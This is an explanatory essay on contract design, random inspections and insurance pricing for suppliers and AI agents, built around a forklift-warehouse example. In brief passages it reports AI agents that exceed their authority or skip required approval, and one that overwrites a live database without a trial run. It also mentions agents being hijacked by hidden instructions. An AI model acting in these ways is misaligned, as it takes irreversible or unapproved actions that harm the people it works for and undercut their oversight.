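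Both simulations use benchmark results from models released in 2025 or earlier, and no provider signed any of these contracts. They also assume that the buyer knows how often each model succeeds and has enough bargaining power to set the terms. The simulations show that inspecting selected results more closely can save money, but a buyer would need to recalculate the payments for current models and exclude contracts that reward deliberate failure.

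### Rare inspections with huge rewards

A buyer can also inspect at random. Suppose careful work costs the forklift supplier 20, and the warehouse can pay an engineer 30 to examine the supplier's records and tell with certainty whether it did that work. If the warehouse always inspects and pays the supplier 20 for confirmed care, it spends 50. If it inspects half the time and pays 40 when an inspection confirms care, a careful supplier still receives 20 on average, but the warehouse's average spending falls to 35. If it inspects one time in 100 and pays 2,000 for confirmed care, it spends 20.3 on average.

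The warehouse can always save a little more by inspecting less often and promising to pay more, but it cannot stop inspecting altogether, because the supplier would then have no reason to be careful. Any contract with some inspections can therefore be replaced by a cheaper one, so there is no best contract. Saig and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the customer would need costly inspections to get the model it wants. Townsend had already noticed a similar result with punishments, where very severe penalties allow audits to become almost arbitrarily rare.

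Few suppliers would accept a 99% chance of receiving nothing, and a warehouse might not have 2,000 to pay. Saig and colleagues show that a best contract exists under either of two restrictions.

One restriction is that an inspection may lower the payment but never raise it. For example, the warehouse could promise a bonus after a clean year, to be withheld if an inspection during the year finds cursory work. Let *π* be the chance of an inspection. The smallest sufficient bonus is then 20/(0.3 + 0.6*π*), and the warehouse's average spending on the bonus and inspections is

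60/(1 + 2*π*) + 30*π*

This comes to 60 without inspections and 50 if the warehouse always inspects. It is lowest, at 45, when the warehouse inspects half the time and offers a bonus of 33.3. Inspecting less often would raise the bonus by more than it saved on inspections.

The other restriction is that the buyer commits to the payments but not to how often it will inspect, so it must be willing to inspect when the time comes. A warehouse that would owe 2,000 after an inspection and nothing otherwise would not inspect, and the supplier would know that. The supplier will believe a threat to inspect only if inspecting lowers the buyer's average payment by at least the cost of the inspection.

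Random inspection can still help under these restrictions, although the saving may be small. In one example by Saig and colleagues, the cheapest fixed inspection rule costs the buyer 6.6 on average. Random inspection costs 6.375 if an inspection can only lower the payment, and 6.315 if the buyer cannot commit to a frequency.

If the buyer wants to commit to an inspection frequency, the supplier has to be able to trust that the buyer will keep to it. Townsend assumes that the two sides have a randomizing device and both know it produces the agreed odds. The warehouse and its supplier could use a public lottery draw to choose the inspection dates.

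### Inspecting the supplier's conduct

The evaluations in Saig and colleagues' model measure results, such as the quality of an answer. *Contracts with Inspections* (Ezra, Leonardi and Russo, 2024; later published as *Contract Design Beyond Hidden-Actions*) models a principal who can inspect the agent's action itself. The principal pays for success unless an inspection shows that the agent did something other than what they agreed.

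In the main example, the agent can make no effort, some effort or full effort, with success rates of 10%, 50% and 100%. Some effort costs the agent 0.1 and full effort costs it 0.35, while a success is worth 1 to the principal. Without inspection, the principal keeps at most 0.5. If it always pays 0.1 to check for full effort, it can keep 0.55.

Ezra and colleagues report that the principal gains 0.61 by inspecting at random three times in seven. However, the agent would earn 0.02 by making no effort and nothing by making full effort under their proposed payment of 0.35. The principal can fix this by paying 0.375 and inspecting one time in three, which lowers its gain to about 0.59. Random inspection is still the best option, though by a smaller margin.

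Ezra and colleagues found that the best fixed inspection plan is easy to compute under very general conditions. The best random plan is also easy to compute if buying one check never raises the cost of adding another. Monitoring software likely meets this condition, since a program that records one activity can often record another at little extra cost. For a somewhat broader class of inspection costs, finding the best random plan can require exponentially many cost queries.

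Fallah and Jordan (2023), in *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, study an inspection that reveals only whether the agent took a costly safety step. The agent also decides how much effort to put into the service, and the principal still has to encourage that effort through pay. Skipping the safety step may cause a harmful side effect, and if it does, the agent receives nothing.

Let *κ* be the cost of the safety step, *α* the chance of harm without it, *β* the chance of an inspection and *T* the average payment. The agent takes the safety step if

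*T* × [1 − (1 − *α*)(1 − *β*)] ≥ *κ*

Paying for results is a poor incentive to prevent rare accidents, because a careless supplier will almost always be paid in full. Suppose a safety step costs a forklift supplier 20 and prevents an accident that would otherwise happen once in 1,000 contracts. Without inspections, the supplier would need an average payment of at least 20,000 to make the step worthwhile, far more than the fleet is worth. If the warehouse inspects 10% of the time, the required payment falls to about 198.

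When inspections become more expensive, Fallah and Jordan's principal inspects less often and pays the agent more. When the safety step becomes more expensive, the principal also pays more, but the best inspection rate can rise or fall, because the higher pay gives the agent more to lose. Fallah and Jordan treat the harm as infinitely bad, so their principal insists on the safety step whatever it costs, but a buyer facing a smaller loss might sensibly accept some risk.

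A regulator or buyer with many agents and few inspectors may concentrate its inspections on the agents that are cheap to inspect and never visit many of the others, even if the agents are otherwise identical. An agent can then benefit from making itself hard to inspect. A buyer should therefore negotiate access to records, logs and test facilities before signing, while the supplier still wants the contract.

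### Information that a supplier gathers before signing

Suppliers also investigate before signing, which can be wasteful. *Gathering Information before Signing a Contract* (Crémer and Khalil, 1992) studies an agent who has been offered a contract and can pay to learn about the conditions of the job before accepting, then refuse if they are unfavourable. It shows that the principal should offer a contract that gives the agent no reason to investigate.

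Suppose that installing a forklift fleet worth 270 costs the supplier 100 if the warehouse floor is good and 200 if it is poor, and the two are equally likely. The supplier will discover the floor's condition during installation anyway, but it can find out before signing by paying 5 for a survey. At a fixed price of 160, it makes an average profit of 10 if it signs without the survey. If it pays for the survey and signs only when the floor is good, it makes an average of 25.

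The survey benefits the supplier but wastes money overall. The fleet is worth more than it costs on either floor, so the two sides should make the deal whatever the survey finds. Instead, they pay 5 for the survey and lose the deal half the time.

The warehouse could remove the motive by raising the price to 190. The survey would then save the supplier 10 half the time, which on average is no more than the survey costs. If both sides can see the floor's condition during installation, a cheaper solution is to pay 110 for a good floor and 190 for a poor one. The supplier again loses only 10 on a poor floor, but the warehouse pays 150 on average.

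In *Gathering Information Before Signing a Contract*, Hoppe and Schmitz report an experiment with 508 participants that gives the theory some support. They found it useful for predicting agents' decisions to gather information and the relative sizes of principals' offers.

The conclusion assumes that the agent will learn the same thing after signing, at no cost and early enough to act on it, so learning it sooner only helps the agent decide whether to refuse the contract. In *Contracts and Productive Information Gathering*, Khalil and Rochet (1997) study an agent that learns its own costs only if it pays to. The principal may then want to encourage or discourage that learning, depending on how expensive the information is.

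In *Strategic information gathering before a contract is offered* (Cremer, Khalil and Rochet, 1998), the agent can investigate before it receives an offer. When the information is neither very cheap nor very expensive, the agent gathers it only some of the time. A buyer may therefore do better to send suppliers its terms early if a survey would be wasteful. A buyer's own research can also have drawbacks. In *Information Gathering by a Principal*, Nosal (2003) finds that a well-informed principal bears indirect strategic costs on top of the direct cost of the information.

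The assumption that the supplier learns about the site for free and in time often fails for automated systems. A supplier that skips a site survey may not learn that its forklifts cannot handle a steep ramp until one tips over. The survey could also show that the deal should not go ahead. If a poor floor raised the installation cost to 300, the fleet would cost more than it was worth there. Surveying first and installing only on a good floor would raise the two sides' average joint gain from 70 to 80, after paying for the survey. The warehouse could buy the survey as a separate small job and receive the results before either side commits to the fleet.

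## Insurance priced on audits and tests

An insurer agrees to pay for accidents before it knows how careful its customer will be. When a warehouse buys liability insurance for its forklifts, the insurer cannot watch how the warehouse runs them, but it can inspect the site, ask for test results and set the policy's terms based on what it learns.

Suppose an accident costs 500. A careless warehouse has a 10% chance of an accident each year, so its expected annual loss is 50. Being careful costs 10 a year and lowers the chance to 2% and the expected loss to 10. A warehouse with no insurance and enough money to pay for an accident would be careful, because it would spend 10 to save 40. If an insurer charges a fixed premium and pays every claim, the warehouse saves 10 by being careless, and the insurer has to charge at least 50 to cover expected claims.

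### What an insurer can change after a check

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a study of American drivers who could let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to accept, and those who accepted then became 30% safer. The offer therefore helped with adverse selection, by showing the insurer which drivers were safer, and with moral hazard, by leading people to drive more safely.

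An insurer can also reduce adverse selection without affecting moral hazard. Suppose half of all warehouses have an expected loss of 10 and half have one of 50, because of layouts that their owners know about and cannot change. Each owner will pay up to 15 more than their expected loss for insurance. If the insurer charges everyone the average of 30, the owners of low-risk warehouses drop out, since they will pay at most 25, and the premium rises to 50 for the rest.

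Now suppose the insurer tests applicants first, and that low-risk warehouses pass 95% of the time and high-risk ones 20% of the time. The insurer can charge about 17 after a pass and 50 after a fail, so nearly all the low-risk warehouses stay. But the test doesn't give warehouses a reason to be careful during the year, because their premiums stay the same whatever they do.

An insurer can encourage care with a deductible, the first part of each loss, which the customer pays. In the earlier example, careful operation lowers the chance of an accident by eight percentage points, so the deductible has to be at least 125 to make spending 10 on care worthwhile. That is a lot for a small firm to lose in one accident. The insurer could instead audit the warehouse without warning during the year and add 10 to the premium if the warehouse fails. If careful and careless warehouses pass at the rates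 given earlier, a deductible of about 31 is enough.

A deductible can also help with adverse selection. If the deductible rises by 100, a warehouse with a 2% chance of an accident pays 2 more on average, and one with a 10% chance pays 10 more. A premium discount of 5 for the higher deductible therefore attracts only the safer warehouse, much as a large warranty attracts only the better supplier.

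Insurers also set a limit, which is the most they will pay, and exclusions, which are kinds of loss they will not pay for. Each decision has a different effect on the two problems:

| Insurer's decision | Adverse selection | Moral hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse applicants that fail | Keeps out the worst risks | Rewards care before the policy starts |
| Set the premium by test result | Keeps low-risk customers from leaving | Rewards later care only if a new test can change the premium |
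| Offer a discount for a higher deductible | Attracts low-risk customers | Makes the customer pay part of each loss |
| Set a limit | Caps the cost of misjudging a customer | Leaves the largest losses with the customer, if it can pay them |
| Exclude a kind of loss | Stops risky firms from buying cover for it | Leaves that whole loss with the customer |
| Require controls, such as human approval | Puts off firms that do not intend to comply | Requires care directly, if the insurer checks |

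### Underwriters Laboratories

Good tests are expensive to develop, and an insurer that pays for one also helps its competitors. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), American property insurers shared the cost by founding Underwriters Laboratories in 1894, when electrical equipment was bringing a new fire hazard into buildings. The laboratory wrote standards, tested products and certified those that passed. The insurers paid for fire damage, so they had a direct interest in strict tests, as did the founders of the German boiler association that became TÜV.

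In practice, insurers came to use the laboratory's mark to judge whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers began to look for it too. Lawmakers later wrote references to such certification into building and electrical codes. Insurers no longer fund the laboratory, but it still tests and certifies products.

In 1996 it introduced a standard for arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. The American electrical code required the devices from 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, although homes and appliances changed in many other ways over those years.

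### Cover for AI agents in late 2026

Most insurance against mistakes by AI agents comes from policies that do not mention AI. According to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, the insurance broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk insurers cover is "silent" in this way. An insurer that has never asked whether a customer uses AI agents cannot reward the customer for testing them.

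Some general insurers are preparing to exclude AI from their policies. In January 2026, a unit of the data company Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for most American commercial insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, one version removes cover for bodily injury as well as for harms such as defamation, while a narrower version leaves bodily injury covered. The insurer WR Berkley has proposed wording that would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG also asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so.

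Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, told insurers that excluding AI would be a "backward step" and that it would advise clients to look for another insurer if theirs did so.

Riedenstein (2025), in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, argues that the threat of losing cover could push companies towards testing and common standards. She points out that precautions such as multi-factor authentication became common when insurers became nervous about cyberattacks in the 2010s. Under an exclusion, the deployer would pay for the whole loss, so a deployer with enough money has a reason to be careful. But a blanket exclusion treats tested and untested systems alike, so it rewards testing only if another insurer covers firms whose systems pass.

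A few specialist insurers cover AI risks. The reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Chaucer and Armilla (2026) announced a joint product with separate AI liability limits of $25 million or more per organisation, supported by certification of the customer's models. QBE covers fines under the European Union's AI Act, but only for customers that can show they comply with the Act's governance requirements.

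The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up backed by the Lloyd's of London insurance market, publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. To earn a certificate, a company must reach set scores in tests that are repeated every quarter. AIUC also revises the standard quarterly. AIUC-1 prescribes specific safeguards against false statements by AI agents, such as filters that check answers against their sources. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, does not mention such statements and requires organisations to define and document their own ways of checking a system.

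According to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026), the voice software company ElevenLabs was the first to take out a policy based on AIUC-1. Before getting the policy, the company's AI agents went through more than 5,000 simulations in which testers tried to make them fail.

Rosanes (2026), in *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*, reported the launch of a policy for small businesses on November 10. According to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, the policy will be available from January 1, 2027, and will cover cases where an AI system exceeds its authority or acts without required approval. This could create moral hazard, because a business whose insurer pays when an AI agent skips the approval step has less reason to make sure that the step works, unless the insurer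 tests it.

The largest AI companies want to buy billions of dollars of cover, but George Lewin-Smith of the AI insurer Testudo said that insurance on that scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth".

### How test scores enter the premium

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives the most detailed explanation of how an insurer could price cover for AI agents. Its lead author, Cristian Trout, and other contributors work for AIUC, which benefits if insurers adopt standards like its own. The report discloses this. According to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026), some people in the insurance industry call its warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products.

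Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, but there are few claims involving AI agents, and the systems change too quickly for old ones to be a good guide. Trout and colleagues propose to fill the gap with tests. Their formula multiplies six quantities and divides by one minus the insurer's profit margin:

premium = severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation ÷ (1 − margin)

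- Severity is the cost of a failure. The insurer estimates it from past incidents and from red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack the system to see how much damage they can make it do.
- Probability is the chance of a failure each time someone uses the system. Until there are enough claims, the insurer estimates it from performance evaluations, which measure how often the system fails under the conditions it will normally face.
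- Exposure is the amount of use, ideally measured directly and not guessed from the customer's revenue.
- The other three factors adjust for the system's design and safeguards, for the industry, and for the risk that many customers have losses at once.

Suppose a bank's AI agent has 100,000 conversations a year and makes a mistake in two of every 10,000, at a cost of $400 each. The expected annual loss is $8,000. If the insurer multiplies this by 1.5 for banking, 0.8 for good safeguards and 1.1 for shared failures, and wants a margin of 20% of the premium, the premium is $13,200.

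The probability is hard to measure this precisely. If an AI agent makes no mistakes in 5,000 simulated conversations, the rule of three gives 95% confidence only that it makes fewer than six mistakes per 10,000 conversations. A cautious insurer that used this upper bound would charge $39,600 for an agent that had made no mistakes in testing. An insurer also cannot use simulated attacks to estimate how often an agent will fail with ordinary customers, because they mainly show how badly it can fail.

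Insurers can also give discounts for good test scores. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and that premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' findings. A 25% discount on the careless warehouse's premium of 50 would be worth 12.5, more than the 10 that careful operation costs. The warehouse would then take care, provided the insurer could tell whether it had.

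The accumulation factor is the hardest to set. Three developers supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, so a fault in one model could affect thousands of policyholders. An insurer might cover 1,000 deployers, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $10 million in a typical year. If they all come from the same rare fault, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average annual payout is the same in both cases, but few insurers could survive a $1 billion loss.

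For now, Trout and colleagues recommend excluding losses caused by failures of the underlying model, including its false statements. The exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the deployer without cover for some of the mistakes it most fears. It also has a limited effect on moral hazard, because a deployer can choose its model and filter the answers but cannot repair the model. Unless the deployer keeps detailed logs, it may be impossible to tell whether the model or the deployer's settings caused a loss.

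### Pricing each task from the AI agent's log

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose pricing individual tasks instead of products. The same model can do little harm when it looks up documents and a great deal when it moves money. Their method reads the log of an AI agent's actions, called a trace, and scores each action on qualities such as how much it could affect and whether anyone can reverse it. Actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, score zero. The method combines the scores with the value of the customer's data and the terms of the policy to estimate the loss *L*. The premium is

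*P* = (1 + *θ*) × E[*L*] + *λ* × CVaR₉₅(*L*)

E[*L*] is the expected loss, and CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The insurer chooses *θ* to add a margin and *λ* to set how much it charges for the risk of a very large loss.

In one worked example, an AI agent has to fix some code and then run a program that overwrites records in a live database. It does so without a trial run. The method estimates a 22.1% chance of failure and a loss of $29,200 if it fails, so the expected loss is $6,453. The average in the worst 5% of cases is $18,327. With *θ* at 0.05, *λ* at 0.3 and a $50 charge for administration, the premium is

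1.05 × 6,453 + 0.3 × 18,327 + 50 = $12,324

Almost all of this comes from the step that overwrites the records. Xu and colleagues assume that a human review costs this kind of customer about $80, so having someone check that step would be far cheaper than insuring it. A rule that stopped irreversible actions with more than a 15% chance of failure would have caught it before it ran.

Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 tasks to compare this method with one flat premium for each product. The method cut the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 per task. Under the flat premium, low-risk customers paid $17,000 to $20,000 too much per task, while some financial firms paid up to $55,000 too little. In the simulation, low-risk customers left and the flat premium rose, as in the warehouse example.

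They also applied the method to 1,000 real logs from AI agents that write code. More accurate premiums did not reduce the worst losses. Adding controls, which sent a task for review when the expected saving was greater than the cost, cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. The controls intervened on 18.8% of tasks, while a panel of AI reviewers achieved the same reduction by intervening on 51.3%.

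These results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. In the simulation, they generated each AI agent's actions from its true chance of failure plus a little random noise, so the method could, as expected, infer the risk from the actions. On 5,000 real coding logs, the same kind of score would rank a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, only modestly better than the 50% expected from guessing.

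The 72% is also a calculation, because the researchers used rules to assign a loss to each real log and assumed how much of that loss a review would prevent. Experts accepted 295 of 300 sampled labels unchanged, which supports the rules but not the dollar amounts. Xu and colleagues say the results can help rank policies but should not be used as final insurance rates.

Premiums alone prevent no losses in the study because, by design, its customers do not change their behaviour when prices change. A real customer facing a premium of $12,324 would probably order a trial run first if that lowered the price. Pricing by task might therefore reduce moral hazard more than the study suggests, but only if the customer learns the price before the AI agent acts.

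The method also works only when tasks resemble each other. Xu and colleagues argue that an insurer can price coverage for an AI agent with a defined job and limited permissions, but not for one that can do anything, because the insurer has no comparable history to learn from.

### When insurers reduce moral hazard

Trout argues that insurance can make firms more careful overall if they previously had too little reason to be careful and the insurer's checks more than make up for the incentive the cover removes. He wrote this while working for AIUC, though he says the company did not fund the research.

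The clearest case is a firm that could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a start-up with assets of only 100 runs the forklifts. Without insurance, it can lose at most 100 in an accident. Careful operation would cost it 10 and save it an average of only 8, so it will be careless. If it has to buy insurance with a deductible of 40 and an unannounced audit that adds 10 to the premium if it fails, careful operation saves it an average of 10.7, so it will be careful. There will also be money to pay anyone it injures.

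But the start-up would not choose this policy, because its expected loss without insurance is 10, while the premium, the deductible and careful operation would cost it about 20 on average. So a law or a customer has to require the insurance. Trout therefore recommends that governments require the major AI developers to insure against catastrophes, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Members pay for each other's accidents, so they have reason to watch each other.

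Insurers make more effort when a single policy could cost them a lot. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get disproportionate attention. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. Studies of pollution insurance show a similar pattern. The insurance appears to have reduced catastrophic risks such as leaks from storage tanks, but it did little to reduce frequent, minor pollution and sometimes made it worse. Most current policies for AI agents are well below $100 million, and insurers are unlikely to send an engineer to inspect a small business that buys one.

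A liability insurer can also save money without preventing any harm. Trout cites research finding that cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help clients conceal damaging information after a breach, and that employment insurers mostly coach firms on avoiding lawsuits. A record of near misses could help a warehouse prevent an accident, but an injured worker's lawyer could use it as evidence of negligence, so an insurer might prefer that the warehouse keep no record. Trout thinks clear and strict liability makes hiding mistakes less attractive, because a firm has to pay however careful it was.

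Insurance has other weaknesses. Claims that arrive decades after the harm, as with asbestos, are too late to change the premium of the firm that caused it. Insurance can also encourage criminals, who may demand a larger ransom from a company whose insurer will pay. This could matter for AI agents that attackers can hijack with hidden instructions.

The evidence from cyber insurance is encouraging but hard to interpret. Trout and colleagues report that the best-performing quarter of insurers paid out an average of 29% of their premiums in claims, more than 20 percentage points below the market average. Their lead over the worst quarter grew from 53 to 74 points when ransomware attacks surged in 2020. In a German survey, losses at insured businesses rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. Better precautions could explain both results, but so could insurers'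 skill at choosing careful customers, which lowers their costs without preventing any attacks.

Anaesthesia provides stronger evidence that insurance can help prevent harm. From the 1980s, American anaesthetists studied their insurers' closed malpractice claims to find out what had gone wrong and how to avoid it. Doctors who adopted the resulting practices got 15% to 25% off their premiums. Deaths fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and many experts attribute much of the decline to the project.

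### Hirshleifer's objection to testing before cover

A test can make deployers worse off even if it is free and perfectly accurate. In *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that people cannot insure against a risk once everyone knows how it has turned out.

Suppose half of all deployers have a hidden flaw in their systems. A deployer with the flaw has an expected loss of 50, and one without it has an expected loss of 10, but nobody, including the deployers, knows who has it. They can all buy insurance for 30. If a public test reveals the flaws before they buy, half of them pay 10 and half pay 50. The average premium is still 30, and the test has prevented no accidents. But it has replaced each deployer's certain payment of 30 with an even chance of paying 10 or 50. For a firm with 100 to spend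 and the same attitude to risk as the risk-averse supplier in the bonus example, this added risk is as bad as losing about 3 for certain.

The objection applies only if deployers know no more than the insurer about which of them have the flaw. If they already know, those without it may refuse to pay the shared premium of 30, and the insurer then can't sustain it, even without a test.

The main reply is that a deployer who learns about a flaw may be able to fix it. Suppose a repair costs 15 and lowers the expected loss from 50 to 10. After the test, a deployer with the flaw pays 15 for the repair and 10 for insurance. Even this total of 25 is less than 30, so everyone gains from the test.

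If the repair costs more, say 30, a deployer with the flaw pays 40 in total, which is more than the shared premium. But the average payment falls to 25, and a risk-averse firm would still choose to have the test before it knew the result. If the repair costs between about 36 and 40, it still saves more than it costs, but the firm would rather share the risk without a test.

Deployers can avoid this choice by buying insurance before the test. The insurer would promise not to raise the premium because of the result and would pay for any repair that saves more than it costs. If a repair costs 15, the insurer could charge every deployer 17.5. Even if it costs 38, the insurer could charge 29, slightly less than without a test. An insurer that can raise the premium at the next yearly renewal protects deployers for only a year, so the promise has to last longer than that.

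Trout and colleagues suggest a version in which the deployer makes the repair. Auditors would examine an insured deployer twice, with time in between to correct any problems. A deployer that corrected them would keep its terms, and one that did not would face a higher premium or lose its cover at renewal. The premium would then depend on whether the deployer had fixed the flaw rather than on its bad luck in having one.

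## When checking makes the parties less careful

In Hirshleifer's objection, a test left deployers worse off even though nobody changed their behaviour. A check can also make behaviour worse by weakening the buyer's threats, encouraging users to stop paying attention, or letting one firm leave the work to another.

### Refusing a fleet that fails

Careful work became profitable when the supplier finished its fleet before the sale and the warehouse bought only fleets that passed the test. But if this rule makes every supplier careful, then any fleet that fails was built carefully and failed by bad luck, so it is still worth 270. At a price of 220, the warehouse gains 50 by buying it anyway. A supplier that foresees this has no reason to spend 20 on care.

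The warehouse will therefore refuse a failed fleet only if enough suppliers skimp that it expects the fleet to be worth less than its price. A cursory fleet is worth 180, so at a price of 220 the warehouse should refuse if the chance that a failed fleet is careful is below four ninths. Since a fail divides the odds that a fleet is careful by 16, this requires at least 7% of suppliers to skimp. At a price of 190, the warehouse gives up more by refusing, so it would refuse only if at least a third of suppliers skimp.

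In the best outcome that the two sides can sustain, just this share of suppliers skimps, and the warehouse refuses some failed fleets and buys others:

| Price | Suppliers that skimp | Warehouse's average gain | Average gain if it could bind itself to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 7% | 43.5 | 47.5 |
| 190 | 33% | 50 | 76 |

A supplier that stands to lose a price of 220 will be careful even if the warehouse refuses only about one failed fleet in eight. At that price, the warehouse loses little by being unable to commit in advance to refusing failed fleets. The problem is much worse for a buyer that has negotiated a low price, because it has more to lose by refusing a fleet.

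### Knowing why a supplier failed

Crémer (1995), in *Arm's Length Relationships*, showed that a principal who can learn about an agent's performance more easily may find it harder to commit to threats, which weakens the agent's incentives.

Dismissal is a good example. Suppose half of all forklift suppliers are able and half are less able. An able supplier's fleet has a 10% chance of a serious failure in its first year if the supplier is careful and a 40% chance if it isn't. A less able supplier's fleet has a 70% chance either way. Being careful costs the supplier 20, and a contract for a second and final year is worth 100 to it.

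If the warehouse sees only whether the fleet failed, it will replace a supplier after a failure, because seven out of eight suppliers whose fleets fail are less able. An able supplier then expects to save 30 by being careful, which is more than the 20 it spends. If the warehouse can also read logs that show how able the supplier is but not how careful it was, it will keep an able supplier even after a failure, because a new one might well be worse. The able supplier then skimps on care in the first year because it is sure to be kept for the second.

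| What the warehouse can see | Failure rate in the first year | Failure rate in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Failures only | 40% | 50.5% |
| Failures and logs | 55% | 47.5% |

The logs help the warehouse choose a supplier for the second year, but they do it much more harm in the first. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) describes Crémer's result as showing that such information is bad for discipline but good for sorting. The warehouse would do better without access to the logs. But if it has access, it gains by reading them once a fleet has failed, and the supplier knows it will.

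Crémer (2010), in *Arm's-Length Relationships without Moral Hazard*, found a similar effect when the agent has private information but makes no hidden effort. Cutting the flow of information between the two sides can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

These results seem to contradict Holmström's finding that an additional signal never hurts the principal, but that finding assumes the parties can commit to their contract. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) point out that if the parties could bind themselves not to renegotiate, observing more could only help, since they could always write a contract that ignored the extra information. If they can renegotiate, this no longer follows.

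Prat's own model shows another way a principal can see too much. The agent is an expert who cares only about appearing able, and the two sides cannot tie pay to results. Suppose a forklift supplier has to choose a slow or a fast setting for each site, and half of all sites need the slow setting while the other half need the fast one. An able supplier always recognises a site that needs the slow setting but can only guess at the others, while a less able supplier guesses at every site. Half of all suppliers are able.

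If the warehouse sees only whether the setting suited the site, suppliers follow their own judgement and are right 62.5% of the time. If the warehouse also sees which setting they chose, a supplier that chose the fast setting on a slow site reveals that it is not able, while one that wrongly chose the slow setting reveals nothing about its ability. All suppliers therefore choose the slow setting whatever they think of the site, and they are right half the time. The warehouse also learns nothing about which of them are able. It would do better to commit to judging suppliers by results without looking at the settings.

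A principal may also be too harsh. Zhu (2019) studies monitoring that responds strongly to effort but is imprecise, such as an alarm that sounds more often when a supplier skimps but also often sounds for no reason. In Zhu's model, a principal with such information cannot commit to being lenient enough. Adding this information to a monitoring system that works well can cause the best contract to collapse, and the agent then makes no effort.

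Even a buyer that keeps its word can weaken the incentive a bonus creates by measuring performance more accurately. Chaigneau and Edmans (2013) consider an agent that cannot pay a fine and earns money only by beating a target. If the target is high enough, the agent needs both effort and luck to reach it, so removing luck from the measurement gives the agent less reason to try. Suppose careful forklift suppliers score 50 on average, careless ones score 40, and the bonus requires 60. If luck gives the scores a standard deviation of 10, careful work raises the chance of a bonus by about 14 percentage points. If a better test halves the standard deviation, careful work raises that chance by only about 2 points.

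The warehouse can fix this by moving the target. With a target of 45, the better test increases the effect of careful work from 38 points to 68. Chaigneau and Edmans also find that more precision benefits the principal by reducing the agent's rent, but that the principal's overall gain from precision falls towards zero as the target rises. A buyer that improves a test should therefore recalculate the bonus before using the new scores.

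### Making a threat believable

The simplest remedy is to choose penalties that the buyer will want to impose. A warehouse that withholds part of the payment gains by keeping that money after a failure, but it loses by refusing a fleet it believes is good. Having a second supplier ready would reduce that loss.

A buyer that orders often may refuse a good fleet to protect its reputation for strictness. At a price of 190, the warehouse loses 80 by refusing a good fleet that failed its test. If it buys one fleet a year, its reputation is worth 26 a year from the next purchase on. That is worth about 234 today if the warehouse values each year's money at 90% of the previous year's, so refusing is worthwhile. At a price of 220, refusing costs 50 and the reputation is worth only about 36, so the warehouse will probably buy the fleet.

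An outside certifier can help because it does not need the forklifts and loses nothing if the sale falls through, except perhaps a client. Its refusal matters only if something stops the warehouse from buying an uncertified fleet, which could be a law forbidding the sale or an insurer refusing to cover the fleet. Similarly, a regulator with a fixed rule can refuse more easily than one that decides each case separately, because rejecting a product that is probably good may seem wasteful in each case. But a fixed rule will sometimes reject such products.

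The buyer and supplier cannot easily create a binding rule by contract, because courts generally refuse to enforce clauses that forbid renegotiation (Attar, Bozzoli and Strausz, 2026, *Self-Revealing Renegotiation*). In a 1919 case, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "those who make a contract, may unmake it."

Renegotiation is tempting because incentives expose a risk-averse supplier to risk that serves no purpose once the work is finished. In the earlier example without a test, the supplier received about 105.5 after a clean year and 50.2 after a failure, for an average of 100. After finishing careful work, it would accept a guaranteed payment of about 98 instead, and the warehouse would save 2. But a supplier that expected this offer would skimp on the work, since it would receive the 98 either way.

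Attar and colleagues propose a contract that discourages the offer without forbidding it. When the buyer offers new terms, the supplier privately reports this to a computer program that administers the contract. The program tosses a virtual coin to decide whether to make the original contract more or less generous to the supplier, and reveals the result only to the supplier. The supplier accepts the buyer's offer only if the original contract has become less generous. Otherwise, it keeps the original contract, and the buyer has to pay more. Because the buyer loses on average by making an offer, it makes none.

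Attar and colleagues prove that in a standard model this contract achieves the same result as a binding promise. They have also written a working proof of concept as a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that carries out an agreement automatically. Companies may be reluctant to let a coin toss change what they owe.

### Users who rely on the machine

Morris and colleagues describe a second type of moral hazard, in which people shift risks onto a machine because they trust it. A pedestrian who watches for distracted human drivers may step in front of a self-driving car, confident that it will stop. In Chandler, Arizona, one driver reported illegally driving around a Waymo car that had waited too long at an intersection. Morris and colleagues suggest that the car's reputation for caution made the driver more willing to take the risk, though they acknowledge that this is an anecdote and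 that newer versions may behave differently.

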